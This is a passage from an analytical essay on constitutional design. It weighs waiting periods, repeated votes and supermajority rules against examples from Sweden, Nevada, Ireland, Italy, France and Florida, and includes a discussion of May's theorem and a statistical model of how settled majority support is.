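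The minimum delay of 13 months is more than twice as long as the patients concerned could expect to live, so nobody who was eligible when the Commons first passed the bill could count on benefiting from a law enacted over the Lords' objections. Mill's officer holds back the man whose judgement he doubts, whereas here the peers doubted the judgement of MPs and dying people had to wait. One can answer that the delay also protected patients whose relatives might press them into an early death. That may be a good reason for caution, but it means protecting one group of patients to the detriment of another. It does not support the soft paternalist's usual assurance that waiting does almost no harm to the person who chooses.

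Delay can also wear people down. Supporters of the bill called the amendments a filibuster. Nation.Cymru's *Assisted dying Bill to fall but issue not going away, say campaigners* (2026) reported that opponents said the Lords had exposed fatal flaws in the bill. Each side may be right about different amendments. A wait meant for reflection should end on its own, but this one did not. Supporters had to find another MP with time for a backbench bill and then win the Commons again, so the Lords' power is partly a rule that the Commons must vote twice.

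The Commons had passed the bill in June 2025 by 314 votes to 291. Its opponents won in 2026 with five fewer votes than they had in 2025, because support fell by 44. Some MPs reconsidered. According to Boston 25 News' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026), Janet Daby, who had backed the bill, told the House that nightmares about death had made her change sides. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not vote, while his predecessor had voted in favour. The totals are consistent with both what a defender of delay can say, that the majority of 23 was evidently not settled, and what a critic can say, that seven determined peers outlasted it.

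Delay favours the status quo as well. Grossmann's paper opens with the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle's story about the philosopher Leibniz, who considered marrying at fifty. The woman asked for time to reflect, Leibniz did the same, and he never married. A proposal for change can fail because either side loses interest, a government falls or a sponsor loses her seat, whereas the status quo continues without a sponsor. If the decision takes effect automatically at the end of the wait, this advantage lasts only as long as the wait. It is larger if supporters have to act again, as they do under the Parliament Act.

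Finally, making someone wait can be insulting. Many jurisdictions require a woman to wait between asking for an abortion and having one. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court upheld a 24-hour wait in Pennsylvania. The controlling opinion found it reasonable to think that people make important decisions better after reflection. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented on this point. He saw no evidence that the delay helped women, and thought it rested on outdated assumptions about their ability to make decisions. Waiting periods can also lead women to have abortions later in pregnancy. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021) studied a Tennessee law that required an extra visit at least 48 hours before an abortion, and found that the share of abortions in the second trimester rose by 62%.

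Defenders of waiting periods for abortion can point out that some governments also impose waits before sterilisation, marriage and divorce. Many defenders support the wait for the sake of the foetus, which is not paternalism toward the woman. The paternalist case for the rule looks weak. The teacher with the water filter can use her fortnight or ignore it, but a pregnant woman cannot suspend the pregnancy until the wait is over. A doctor who doubts that she has made up her mind can also ask her.

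This last point matters for a people, because the only way to ask a people is to hold another vote. A voter who has studied customs law for twenty years has to wait with everyone else, since her part of the decision can't take effect separately. A wait that applies to every constitutional amendment also singles nobody out, because it reflects a doubt about majorities in general, including the one that wrote it. If a national parliament made only one region wait before its referendums took effect, the people of that region would have much the same complaint as the women in Pennsylvania.

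### Emergencies

A waiting period without exceptions may prevent a country from acting when it must. Finland's constitution addresses this with a fast track. Normally, parliament votes by simple majority to leave a constitutional amendment pending until after the next election, and the new parliament must then pass it by a two-thirds majority. If five sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent, parliament can pass it without waiting for an election, still by a two-thirds majority. When all 200 members vote, any 34 can block the fast track.

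Presumably, the idea is that near-unanimity can replace a waiting period. Five sixths of a parliament will usually include much of the opposition, whose members have good reason to object if the government is being rash. But that many members can also agree on a change that isn't urgent. In 2018, Finland's parliament used the fast track to weaken the constitutional protection of private communications so that it could pass intelligence laws that officials had been preparing for several years.

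Fear also produces agreement. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US House of Representatives passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1. Both votes would have met Finland's five-sixths threshold. On Elster's account, a legislature most needs to wait when it is afraid, so a five-sixths rule may lift the delay in the cases the delay was made for. A sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, seems better suited to emergencies, because the government can act immediately and legislators decide again when they are calmer. Congress attached such clauses to parts of the Patriot Act. However, a sunset clause does not help if the measure is irreversible, and legislators may renew the law out of habit.

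### A fixed wait and the four questions

In the most basic kind of waiting period, a decision made by a simple majority takes effect after a set number of months unless a simple majority cancels it first.

A waiting period can remedy haste, missing information and careless drafting, provided it is long enough for whichever of these it is meant to address. It does little about lasting hatred or a lie that nobody refutes.

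When a waiting period ends on a fixed date, a majority that was sure from the start loses only time. The House of Lords' power to delay bills is worse in this respect, because a delayed bill fails unless its supporters reintroduce it.

Who can remove or shorten a waiting period depends on whether it is set by ordinary law or by a constitution. The Commons could shorten the Lords' delay by an ordinary act, although it had to wait out the old delay first. If the waiting period is in a constitution that only two thirds of parliament can amend, a simple majority may have to accept a rule it opposes, even though the rule only delays its decisions.

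A waiting period puts a burden only on change, but its designers could reduce this imbalance by exempting decisions that are easy to reverse and by letting supporters bring a rejected proposal back after a wait of the same length.

A waiting period is soft paternalism toward hasty voters, and for everyone else it is a burden that comes with deciding together. Whether that burden is reasonable depends mostly on how long the wait is. A six-month wait before leaving a customs union gives hospitals time to find new suppliers. A five-year wait would outlast most parliaments that voted to leave, and it is hard to think of anything voters could learn in the fifth year that they couldn't have learned in the first.

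## Voting twice

A repeated-vote rule is harder for a proposal's supporters to satisfy than a waiting period, which can pass without anyone acting. They must stay organised and win a majority again. In exchange, the second vote gives evidence of whether the majority still wants the proposal, which nobody learns if a decision simply takes effect after six months.

### Sweden's two decisions

Sweden's constitution consists of four fundamental laws. One of them, *The Instrument of Government* (2024), covers parliament, government and basic rights, and sets out how to amend all four.

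1. The government or a member puts a proposal before the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, at least nine months before the next election. The Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution can waive the nine months if five sixths of its members agree.
2. The Riksdag votes. If the proposal passes, it is pending until after the election.
3. Within fifteen days, a tenth of the members can move to hold a referendum on the pending proposal. The motion succeeds if a third of the members vote for it.
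4. The country elects a new Riksdag. If there is a referendum, it takes place on the same day.
5. The new Riksdag votes on the proposal in identical wording. It can adopt or reject the text but cannot amend it.

Summaries of the procedure disagree about the majority, some calling it simple and others absolute. Under the Instrument of Government, a decision needs more than half of those voting unless another provision sets a different threshold, and the article on amendments doesn't set one. If 300 of the 349 members vote, 151 are enough, both before and after the election. Ordinary laws need the same majority, so the whole difference lies in the repetition and the election. (Another proposal pending over the 2026 election would require two thirds of all members at the second vote.)

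The nine months run from the day the proposal reaches the Riksdag to election day, not from one vote to the next. Parties and voters therefore have the text well before the election, but the Riksdag's first vote can come late. In 2026 it voted on a package of amendments on 20 May, less than four months before the election of 13 September, and voted again on 11 November, less than six months after the first vote. According to the committee's account of pending proposals (Riksdag, 2026), another proposal would normally require the first vote at least four months before the election, a deadline the May vote would have missed by a week.

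The referendum can only stop a proposal. It does so if a majority votes No and the No votes exceed half of the valid votes cast in the election. If the proposal survives, the new Riksdag can still reject it. Sweden has never held a referendum of this kind.

The Riksdag explains in *Constitutional amendments pending decision* that the procedure protects democracy by leaving time for reflection and for making sure that the consequences have been thoroughly considered. That is close to the soft paternalist's reason for holding the man on the bridge. But the procedure also gives voters a chance to replace the members. This protects voters from representatives who misjudge or ignore what they want, which isn't paternalism toward the voters.

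### Three amendments in one vote

The package of 2026 had three parts:

- Anyone who is pregnant has the right to end the pregnancy, under rules that parliament lays down in ordinary law. The law may set special limits for people who are not Swedish citizens.
- A law may take Swedish citizenship away from people with a second nationality if they obtained it by false information or other improper conduct, or if a court has convicted them of a crime that seriously harms Sweden's vital interests.
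- A law may restrict freedom of association for groups that commit serious crimes for profit or other improper advantage.

In May, members could still try to change parts of the package. The Riksdag committee's report, *En grundlagsskyddad aborträtt samt utökade möjligheter att begränsa föreningsfriheten*, records three attempts. The Left Party's member wanted to drop the changes on citizenship and protect abortion for foreign women too. The Green member wanted to drop the changes on both citizenship and association. The Centre Party's member wanted abortion protection without the exception for foreign women and a narrower wording on crime.

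The Centre objected to the kind of defect that a slow procedure should catch. A cross-party commission had studied these questions since 2023 and proposed limiting the criminal ground to threats to national security and crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. The government instead took the phrase "vital interests" from a separate opinion attached to the commission's report. According to the Centre, the organisations the government consulted hadn't realised they were supposed to comment on the separate opinions. The committee's majority considered the groundwork sufficient, and the Riksdag sided with the majority.

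After the election, no such changes were possible. The Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om abort, medborgarskap och föreningsfrihet* (2026) reported before the vote that the Left and the Greens objected mainly to the citizenship clause but opposed the whole package, since members could only adopt or reject all of it. It passed in November by 292 votes to 51, with 6 members absent, and the Riksdag's record shows that all 51 No votes came from those two parties. Omni's *MP kommer att rösta mot abortlag* quotes the Greens as saying that they wanted to protect abortion in the constitution, but that a Yes would have been a vote for everything. Dagen's *MP och V röstade nej till att införa abort i grundlagen* noted that the Christian Democrats, some of whom had had the most trouble with the abortion clause, voted Yes.

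The election changed who held the majority. The four parties that had backed the outgoing government fell from 176 seats to 173, and the other four rose from 173 to 176. A package written by a right-of-centre government therefore passed a Riksdag in which the left and centre had more seats, which is good evidence that it was more than the project of one temporary majority.

It is much weaker evidence of what voters thought of the three amendments. The six parties that voted Yes in November held 297 of the 349 seats, so a vote for almost any party was a vote for the package. A voter who wanted abortion protection but opposed the citizenship clause had to choose between parties that would pass both and parties that would reject both. Six other packages of constitutional amendments were awaiting the same election, on subjects from the dismissal of parliamentary ombudsmen to emergency powers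 in wartime. Voters also had to decide who should govern.

A referendum would not have helped much, because the ballot would have contained the same package. The Left and the Greens also had only 42 seats in May, enough to move for a referendum but far short of the 117 votes needed to pass the motion.

Packages also create a more general problem for repeated votes. Suppose a parliament consists of three equal groups, and each strongly wants one amendment and mildly dislikes the other two. Each amendment would lose on its own by two to one, but all three can pass unanimously as a package, because each group accepts two it dislikes to get the one it wants. A second vote on the same package will probably give the same result, however long members have reflected. There is no sign that the Swedish package was a bargain like this, since its supporters broadly backed all three parts, but voting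 twice could not have revealed one.

The identical-wording rule is defensible because, if the new Riksdag could amend a pending text, it could pass something that no voter had seen before the election, and the repeated vote would lose most of its point. A better solution would be to require separate votes for amendments on separate subjects. Each part would still have to pass in identical wording, but members could confirm one and reject another.

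The text confirmed by the second vote was also fairly open. Entrevue (2026) points out that parliament still has to pass an ordinary law defining which crimes can cost people their citizenship. Edlund adds in the newspaper *Internationalen* that the split among the left-of-centre parties could make such a law difficult to pass if they form the government. Ordinary law will also settle the details of the right to abortion, as long as it doesn't make the right illusory. Once the slow procedure has given parliament permission to legislate, a simple majority can therefore decide much of the substance in a single vote.

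### France's ten-year wait

The French constitution of September 1791 took repetition much further. It acknowledged that the nation had an inalienable right to change its constitution, but it barred the next two legislatures, of two years each, from proposing any change. After that, three consecutive legislatures had to express the same wish to amend an article. The fourth, enlarged by 249 members, would then meet as an Assembly of Revision and decide.

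The first legislature met in October 1791, so the two barred legislatures would have sat until 1795 and the three that had to concur until 1801. Even if every French citizen had agreed on an amendment on the first day, no one could have lawfully made it for about ten years.

The constitution of 1791 lasted less than one legislative term. On 10 August 1792, insurgents stormed the Tuileries palace in Paris. The Legislative Assembly suspended the king and called elections for a National Convention, which abolished the monarchy on 21 September. Several things contributed to the constitution's fall. France was at war and losing, few people trusted the king after his attempt to flee in 1791, and his vetoes had blocked measures that the Assembly considered urgent. The constitution did have clauses under which the king would count as having abdicated, but under its revision rule nobody could lawfully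 take away his veto or abolish his office before 1801, so his opponents had little reason to wait for an election.

The French rule does badly on the test of whether a device ends once the defect is gone. Any haste or excitement that might have affected a decision in 1791 would have passed long before 1801, and a majority that was still certain after five years would have had to wait another five. Under the Swedish rule, a determined majority has to win one more election, whereas the French rule would have held back people who had long since made up their minds. That is hard paternalism to the extent that the rule was meant to protect them from themselves, but many of its drafters probably wanted to protect the settlement they had just made from everyone else.

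### Nevada asks the voters themselves

In Nevada, citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures. Since 1962, such an amendment has had to win a majority at two consecutive general elections, which are two years apart. Voters answer the same question both times, so we learn much more about their opinion of a proposal from a Nevada election than from a Swedish one.

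The table gives the share of Yes votes for eight of these amendments. The last two figures for 2026 come from the unofficial count that the Pahrump Valley Times reported the morning after the election in *Nevada voters approve abortion rights and voter ID constitutional amendments*.

| Amendment | First vote | Second vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | 59% (1998) | 65% (2000) | Adopted |
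| Ban on same-sex marriage | 70% (2000) | 67% (2002) | Adopted |
| Higher minimum wage | 68% (2004) | 69% (2006) | Adopted |
| Open electricity market ("energy choice") | 72% (2016) | 33% (2018) | Rejected |
| Half of electricity from renewable sources | 59% (2018) | 58% (2020) | Adopted |
| Open primaries and ranked-choice voting | 53% (2022) | 47% (2024) | Rejected |
| Right to abortion | 64% (2024) | 63% (2026) | Adopted |
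| Identification for voters | 73% (2024) | 62% (2026) | Adopted |

Most initiated amendments that have passed a first vote have also passed the second, often with almost the same share. In those cases, supporters had to wait two years and campaign again for the same result. Reversals are rarer, but some proposals that looked certain to win have lost the second vote. A limit on property taxes won more than three quarters of the vote in 1978 and lost in 1980.

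The comparison is slightly biased against the second vote, because only proposals that pass the first reach it. A proposal that wins 53% may have been lucky in its timing or its opponents, while an equally popular but unlucky one is eliminated in the first vote. Support will therefore tend to fall the second time, even if nobody has thought any harder about the question.

Voters may reverse themselves because circumstances have changed, not because their first vote was hasty. They could have been right both times about the property tax limit. Between the two votes, the legislature cut property taxes itself, so voters in 1980 were comparing the same proposal with a better status quo.

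The most striking case is the energy choice amendment, which would have ended NV Energy's near-monopoly and let customers choose their electricity supplier. NV Energy stayed neutral in 2016 but spent more than $60 million against the proposal in 2018. The supporters, led by a casino company and a data-centre company, spent about half as much. The state's utilities commission reported in 2018 that opening the market would probably raise bills, at least for some years.

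Voters may have learned about a cost that few people had mentioned in 2016, and NV Energy may also have bought a result that protected its own business. The second vote gave the company two years to prepare for a fixed date, much as the wait before a Swiss law takes effect gives opponents time to organise. Some of the company's money paid for information. But a voter who changed sides because of an advertisement isn't necessarily better informed than before, and a second vote is just as vulnerable to a misleading campaign as a first one.

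Ranked-choice voting lets voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Its supporters outspent its opponents by a wide margin in both campaigns but still lost the second, so money doesn't explain the defeat. The electorate had changed between the two votes, because consecutive general elections alternate between presidential years and midterms, when far fewer people vote. About one million Nevadans voted in 2022 and nearly one and a half million in 2024.

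If everyone who voted in 2022 had voted the same way in 2024, they would have cast about 530,000 Yes votes out of a million. The Yes total would then have come to 47% of one and a half million, or 705,000, if about 35% of the extra half million voters had voted Yes. So the proposal could have gone from winning to losing without anyone changing their mind. Some people probably did, but we can't tell how many from the vote totals alone.

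If the whole reversal had come from turnout, no one's choice would have been hasty or ignorant. The group would have reversed itself without a defect in any member, just as the two forest owners drop their plan although neither has changed their view. One can still defend the rule, because a constitution governs both people who always vote and people who vote only in presidential years, and it is reasonable to ask for a majority among both. But that defence is about whose votes should count, not about protecting voters from their own mistakes.

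A proposal that wins in both a presidential and a midterm year can fairly be said to have a settled majority, meaning one that persists after time, information and argument. But that majority may not last. Nevadans adopted a ban on same-sex marriage with about two thirds of the vote in both 2000 and 2002, and in 2020, 62% voted to repeal it. The first two votes had measured opinion accurately, but they were only two years apart, which is a short time compared with the life of a constitution.

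Nevada also has an example of what Sweden's procedure lacks. In 1994, voters approved term limits for elected officials and judges in a single question. Before the second vote, the state supreme court split the question into two. In 1996, voters confirmed the limits for officials and rejected them for judges. A second vote on the original question probably could not have shown that difference.

### Italy: from parliament to the people

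A confirmatory referendum is a popular vote that must approve, or may reject, a decision already made by parliament or an earlier vote. Article 138 of the Italian constitution combines such a referendum with a repeated vote in parliament. Each of the two chambers must vote twice on an amendment, with at least three months between its votes. At the second vote, the amendment needs an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all members, present or not.

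If the amendment wins two thirds in both chambers at the second vote, it becomes law without a referendum. If it wins only an absolute majority, a fifth of the members of either chamber, 500,000 voters or five regional councils have three months to demand a referendum. A simple majority of valid votes then decides, whatever the turnout.

Italy used this procedure in March 2026 for a law separating the careers of judges and prosecutors. Parliament had completed its votes in October 2025 without reaching a two-thirds majority. Members of the opposition asked for the referendum hoping to stop the law, and members of the governing majority asked for it because they wanted the public to endorse the law.

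The repeated votes in parliament required by Article 138 give the same members three months to reconsider, with no election in between. Party discipline usually makes the second vote predictable, and this part of the procedure resembles a short waiting period. The referendum, by contrast, tests whether parliament's majority is also a majority of the people. In 2016, parliament passed a reform of the Senate by an absolute majority after its members had had plenty of time to think, and 59% of voters rejected it.

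The referendum isn't paternalism toward voters, because it protects them from a decision of their representatives. It resembles a client's veto over a contract their lawyer has negotiated. However, even when a confirmatory referendum asks a single clear question, voters may not answer only that question. Matteo Renzi, Italy's prime minister in 2016, had promised to resign if he lost, and many people voted against him to get rid of him.

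The two-thirds exemption rests on the same idea as Finland's fast track, that a very large majority of members can replace another safeguard. In 2012, during a debt crisis and under pressure from European institutions and the financial markets, Italy's parliament added a balanced-budget requirement to the constitution. More than two thirds of the members of each chamber voted for it, so nobody could demand a referendum. If the purpose of the referendum is to find out whether parliament speaks for the people, agreement among the parties is a poor reason to skip it, because the parties may agree with one another without agreeing with their voters.

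### Ireland votes again

In Ireland, every constitutional amendment needs a simple majority in a referendum. Since a 1987 Supreme Court judgment, governments have generally put major European treaties to the people in this way. On two occasions, voters rejected a treaty and then approved it about sixteen months later.

| Referendum | Yes votes | No votes | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
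| Treaty of Nice, June 2001 | 453,000 | 529,000 | 46% | 35% |
| Treaty of Nice, October 2002 | 906,000 | 535,000 | 63% | 49% |
| Treaty of Lisbon, June 2008 | 752,000 | 862,000 | 47% | 53% |
| Treaty of Lisbon, October 2009 | 1,214,000 | 595,000 | 67% | 59% |

The vote counts suggest that the two reversals had different causes, although the percentages look similar. On the Treaty of Nice, the No side won slightly more votes in 2002 than in 2001, while the Yes vote doubled. Probably few people changed sides, and the treaty passed because many who had stayed at home in 2001 voted for it. On the Treaty of Lisbon, the No vote fell by more than a quarter of a million although turnout rose, so many No voters must have changed their minds or stayed at home.

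Supporters of the second votes can point to the defects that soft paternalists worry about. Only about a third of the electorate voted in the first referendum on the Treaty of Nice. In 2008, opponents of the Treaty of Lisbon used the slogan "If you don't know, vote No", and surveys afterwards found that many people had voted No because they did not understand the treaty. Some believed it would bring conscription into a European army.

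The question had also changed by the second vote. Before the second vote on Nice, the government added to the amendment a clause barring Ireland from joining a common European defence without another referendum. Before the second vote on Lisbon, the other member states promised that Ireland would keep a European commissioner, and gave guarantees on taxation, neutrality and abortion. The financial crisis had meanwhile made many people more anxious to stay close to the European Union. A voter who said No in 2008 because she feared losing the commissioner could say Yes in 2009 without having been wrong before. In such a case, the second vote concludes a negotiation rather than correcting a mistake.

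Critics replied that the government would have kept asking until it got the answer it wanted. That cannot be checked, but the critics were right about the pattern. When voters approved the Single European Act in 1987 and the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, no government suggested asking them again in case they had been hasty. Yet voters who had not read a treaty were equally uninformed whichever way they voted.

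Bringing back a defeated proposal is normal in politics. Irish voters rejected divorce in 1986 and accepted it in 1995 by about 9,000 votes, and few people would say that the first vote should have closed the question for ever. The length of the gap matters, since nine years bring new voters and new experience. It also matters who can reopen the question. Irish citizens cannot force a referendum by petition, so only the government's side could ask for another vote, and people who regretted a Yes had no way to do the same.

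### Repeating only one answer

Suppose the friends of Feinberg's drunk man asked him the next morning to reconsider a deal only if he had turned it down. They would plainly care more about the deal than about his judgement, even though they would be right that a drunk man's refusal may be as ill-considered as his consent.

The fourth question, whether a device burdens all options equally, is meant to detect this. Suppose opinion is evenly divided and each referendum is a coin toss. If the government repeats the vote only after a No, Yes has two chances and wins three times out of four. If the constitution requires a second vote only after a Yes, as in Nevada, Yes must win both and succeeds one time in four. In practice, most people vote the same way again, so the advantage is smaller, but it still favours the same side.

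Nevada and Sweden therefore also fail the fourth question, but in the opposite direction from Ireland. They require a second vote only when the first approves a change, so an uninformed No keeps the status quo without anyone having to confirm it.

Their rules have two justifications that Ireland's practice lacks. First, the rules are fixed in advance and apply to every amendment, so nobody can decide to hold a second vote because they dislike the result of the first. Second, they also apply to repeals. Someone who wants to remove an amendment from Nevada's constitution by petition must win twice as well, so people who defend the status quo today may later bear the same burden. A mistaken Yes, like a mistaken exit from the customs union, may also be harder to undo than a mistaken No. After the Brexit referendum of 2016, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that leaving the European Union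 should have required two popular votes.

Ireland's practice of repeating a referendum after a No looks worse when we consider which result is harder to reverse. After a No to the Treaty of Lisbon, the government could still negotiate and ask again. A Yes committed the country to a treaty that it could change only with the agreement of every other member state, so irreversibility was a stronger reason for a second vote after a Yes than after a No.

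A constitution could avoid the problem by repeating votes whichever side wins. For example, it could require two matching results, with a third vote if the first two differ. This treats both sides alike and catches every reversal, but the country would have to vote at least twice on every amendment, including hopeless ones. Voters might tire of this, and low turnout would then bring back the doubt about whether the result represents the people.

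Another possibility is to repeat only close results, for example by holding a second and final vote whenever the winning side got less than 55%. The first Irish votes on Nice and Lisbon, which No won with about 54% and 53%, would have led to exactly the reruns that took place. But the Yes to divorce in 1995 would also have gone back to the voters, and supporters of the European treaties would have known that a narrow win would not be enough for them either, which would have removed the critics' main complaint.

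The weakness of this rule is that voters can change their minds even after a large majority approves a measure. Under the rule, Nevadans could still have reversed their 53% vote for ranked-choice voting. But the energy choice measure, which won 72% in 2016, would have gone straight into the constitution, although two thirds of voters rejected it two years later.

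## Supermajorities

A majority gets its way if it outlasts a waiting period or, in Nevada, wins two elections in a row. Under a supermajority rule, a measure can win a majority in every vote and still fail each time.

In November 2024, Floridians voted on a constitutional amendment that would have protected abortion until a foetus can survive outside the womb. About 6.1 million people (57%) voted Yes and 4.5 million (43%) voted No. Florida requires 60% for constitutional amendments, so the proposal failed, and a state law banning most abortions after six weeks of pregnancy stayed in force.

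Haste is unlikely to explain the 57% Yes vote. Americans had been arguing about abortion for fifty years, and the campaign for this amendment had lasted about eighteen months. Some Yes voters may still have been mistaken about what it would do, but the rule gave them no chance to find out and change their vote. It also gave the others no way to prove that they meant theirs. An officer who followed the same rule would keep holding the man on the bridge even after hearing that he knew it was unsafe.

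Supporters can still collect signatures for another referendum and hope to gain the three points they need to reach 60%. Floridians can also elect legislators who would repeal the six-week ban, which takes only a simple majority in each chamber and the governor's signature. But if support stays at 57%, further referendums will not put the right into the constitution.

Florida's voters adopted the 60% rule themselves in 2006, with just under 58% of the vote. That share would not have met the new threshold, but repealing the rule now requires 60%.

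### May's theorem and the weight of a No

The standard formal argument for simple majorities is the theorem behind the fourth question, which the American mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. It concerns a choice between two options, here a change and the status quo. Everyone votes for one of them or abstains, and a voting rule turns the ballots into a win for the change, a win for the status quo or a tie. May set four conditions:

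- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of ballots.
- Anonymity: if two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if all voters switch sides, the result switches too, and a tie stays a tie.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning, and one voter moves towards it while nobody else moves, that option wins.

Simple majority rule meets all four conditions, and May proved that no other rule does. The proof is short.

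1. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who cast which ballot, so the result depends only on how many votes each side has.
2. Suppose both sides have the same number. If everyone switches, the numbers stay the same, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires a win for one side to become a win for the other. Only a tie satisfies both requirements.
3. Starting from that tie, let one person who abstained vote for the change. By positive responsiveness, the change now wins, and it goes on winning as more abstainers join it. So the change wins whenever it has more votes.
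4. By neutrality, the same holds for the status quo.

A 60% rule satisfies anonymity, since every ballot in Florida counted the same no matter who cast it. But it violates neutrality because it favors the status quo, which won with 43% of the vote and would still have won, with 57%, if every voter had switched sides.

A supermajority rule gives each No vote more weight than each Yes vote. A proposal needs one and a half Yes votes for every No vote to reach 60%, two to reach two thirds, and four to reach 80%. Floridians who voted No on the abortion amendment, which needed 60%, therefore had one and a half times as much influence per head as those who voted Yes. This is the basis of the charge that supermajority rules amount to minority rule.

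Defenders reply that a supermajority rule lets a minority block a change but not impose one. This is a good answer if people remain free to do as they like when a proposal fails, but it is much less convincing if the status quo is itself a rule that the state enforces. For example, a woman in Florida who is eight weeks pregnant lives under the abortion law that 43% of voters preferred.

May's theorem cannot settle the matter, because it doesn't show that a voting rule should be neutral between the options. If one option is harder to undo, as leaving the customs union may be, that is a reason to treat the options differently. A fixed waiting period also departs from neutrality, but only until it ends, whereas a 60% rule does so for as long as it is in force.

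### Is a large majority a settled one?

A soft paternalist could defend a supermajority as evidence that support for a proposal would last. Opinion shifts, so a proposal that wins 51% of the vote might have lost two days later, while one that wins 60% would probably have won on any day that month. On this view, the threshold does the same job as a second vote at less expense.

A numerical example illustrates the argument. Let a proposal's settled support be the average share of Yes votes it would win if people voted on many different days. The result on one polling day differs from settled support because of the news, the weather, the last advertisements and who turns out. Suppose these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so that about two thirds of results land within 2 points of settled support. Suppose also that nobody knew anything about settled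 support before the vote.

A 52% result is then one standard deviation above half, which leaves about a 16% chance that settled support is below half. A 55% result is two and a half standard deviations above half, and the chance falls to under 1%.

If the proposal wins 52% twice, and the errors on the two days are independent, they will partly cancel out. The average of the two results has a standard deviation of 2 divided by the square root of 2, or about 1.4 points, and the chance that settled support is below half drops to 8%. A single vote would need about 52.8% to give the same assurance.

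The calculation depends on an assumed error of 2 points in a single vote. The Nevada results allow a rough check. Among the seven pairs of votes other than energy choice, the first and second results typically differed by about 5 points. Each difference reflects the errors in two votes, so the typical error in a single vote is nearly 4 points. This estimate is crude because circumstances and turnout changed between the votes, and because proposals that failed the first time were not voted on again. The table gives the chance that settled support is below half, for errors of 2 and of 4 points.

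| Yes share | One vote, 2 points | Two such votes, 2 points | One vote, 4 points | Two such votes, 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 16% | 8% | 31% | 24% |
| 55% | 0.6% | 0.02% | 11% | 4% |
| 57% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 60% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

If the error is 2 points, a state doesn't need a 60% rule to identify settled majorities, because a 55% vote is already nearly conclusive. The defence of the rule looks much better if the error is 4 points, because a state would then have to require a little over 59% to be 99% sure of a settled majority after one vote.

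But the same state should accept a second vote instead. Whatever the size of the error, winning 57% twice is as good evidence as winning 59.9% once. If Florida had held another vote on its abortion amendment and got the same result, the two votes together would have been almost as strong evidence as a single 60% result. A third vote at 57% would have made the evidence stronger than that. A rule meant to detect settled majorities would count repeated wins in a proposal's favour, but Florida's rule does not.

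A second vote is weaker evidence if the errors in both votes have a common cause, such as the same misleading campaign. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, two votes at 52% give only as much evidence as one at 52.3%. A gap of a year or two helps, because the news will be different and someone may have refuted the campaign's claims.

A high threshold is worse at catching what a campaign has left out. Nevada's energy choice amendment won 72% in its first vote, which would have satisfied even a two-thirds rule. On the bell curve with an error of 4 points, the chance that settled support was below half would have been less than one in ten million, yet the amendment lost the second vote heavily. The bell curve describes random ups and downs in opinion, but the problem in 2016 was that voters had heard only one side.

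A supermajority rule also adds no delay. If 61% of voters are furious in the week of the referendum, a 60% rule lets them pass the measure immediately. So the evidence defence supports, at most, letting a large majority skip a second vote, roughly as Finland and Italy do. It does not support rejecting a proposal because its majority was smaller.

### Sweden's two-thirds rule

Sweden already required two votes with an election in between, and a reform that takes effect on 1 April 2027 adds a supermajority. More than half of all members of the Riksdag will have to support an amendment at the first vote, and two thirds, or 233 of 349, at the second. Because the threshold is a share of all members, staying away from the second vote will have the same effect as voting No. The Riksdag will also have to count the votes every time. Since 1975, it has passed about half of the 90 laws enacting or amending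 fundamental laws by acclamation, with members calling out their approval.

The reform went through the old procedure.

- In March 2023, a committee with members from every party in the Riksdag proposed it. Ruotsi (2025), in *Political Consensus in the Balance*, notes that no one attached a dissenting opinion.
- In April 2025, the government put it before the Riksdag. The Sweden Democrats, who supported the government without being part of it, came out against the two-thirds rule in May.
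- On 1 October 2025, the Riksdag adopted it for the first time.
- On 15 October, 38 Sweden Democrats asked for a referendum. The motion needed 117 votes, a third of all members. According to the Riksdag, it got 70 on 21 October, with 257 against and 22 absent.
- On 4 November 2026, after the election, the Riksdag adopted it for good. Teige (2026), in *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards*, gives the result as 284 to 61. The vote table in the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) has 61 Sweden Democrats voting No and their remaining member absent.

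The old rule required only a majority of those voting, but the 284 votes for the reform came from 81% of all members, comfortably above the threshold it introduced. The reform therefore avoids a fair complaint about Florida, where 58% of voters imposed a 60% requirement on all later voters. The vote doesn't show that Swedish voters wanted the rule, since the Riksdag declined to ask them and the election was about many other things.

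The Swedish Government's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* ("Stronger protection for democracy and the independence of the courts", 2025) gives its reasons for requiring a two-thirds majority to amend the constitution. Nearly all amendments since 1975 have had broad support, but only by custom. The old rules let a narrow majority rewrite central parts of the constitution to strengthen its own hold on power. The government pointed to countries where such changes had come suddenly, often with the claim that they expressed the will of the people. It argued that a two-thirds rule would help democracy get through temporary dips and protect it when a "hastily flared-up" public opinion questions basic principles. It added that constitutional decisions should take account of the minority's interests and views.

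Some of this is close to Madison's case for a senate and sounds like soft paternalism toward the public, but the old procedure already dealt with sudden opinion. The government wrote that the two votes and the election prevent hasty decisions and give some guarantee that a stable majority of voters accepts a change. A majority that survives an election has passed that test, yet the two-thirds rule can still stop it. The rule also cannot distinguish a temporary shift in opinion from a lasting one. An amendment supported by 60% of the Riksdag through five elections in a row would fail every time.

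Politicians who use a narrow majority to entrench themselves act deliberately rather than in haste, so a supermajority rule against this protects voters from their representatives. The rule probably makes most sense as this kind of protection, although it can fail here too. In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's alliance won more than two thirds of the seats with about 53% of the party-list vote, and then wrote a new constitution without needing votes from any other party. This is less likely in Sweden, where the electoral system gives parties seats much more nearly in proportion to their votes.

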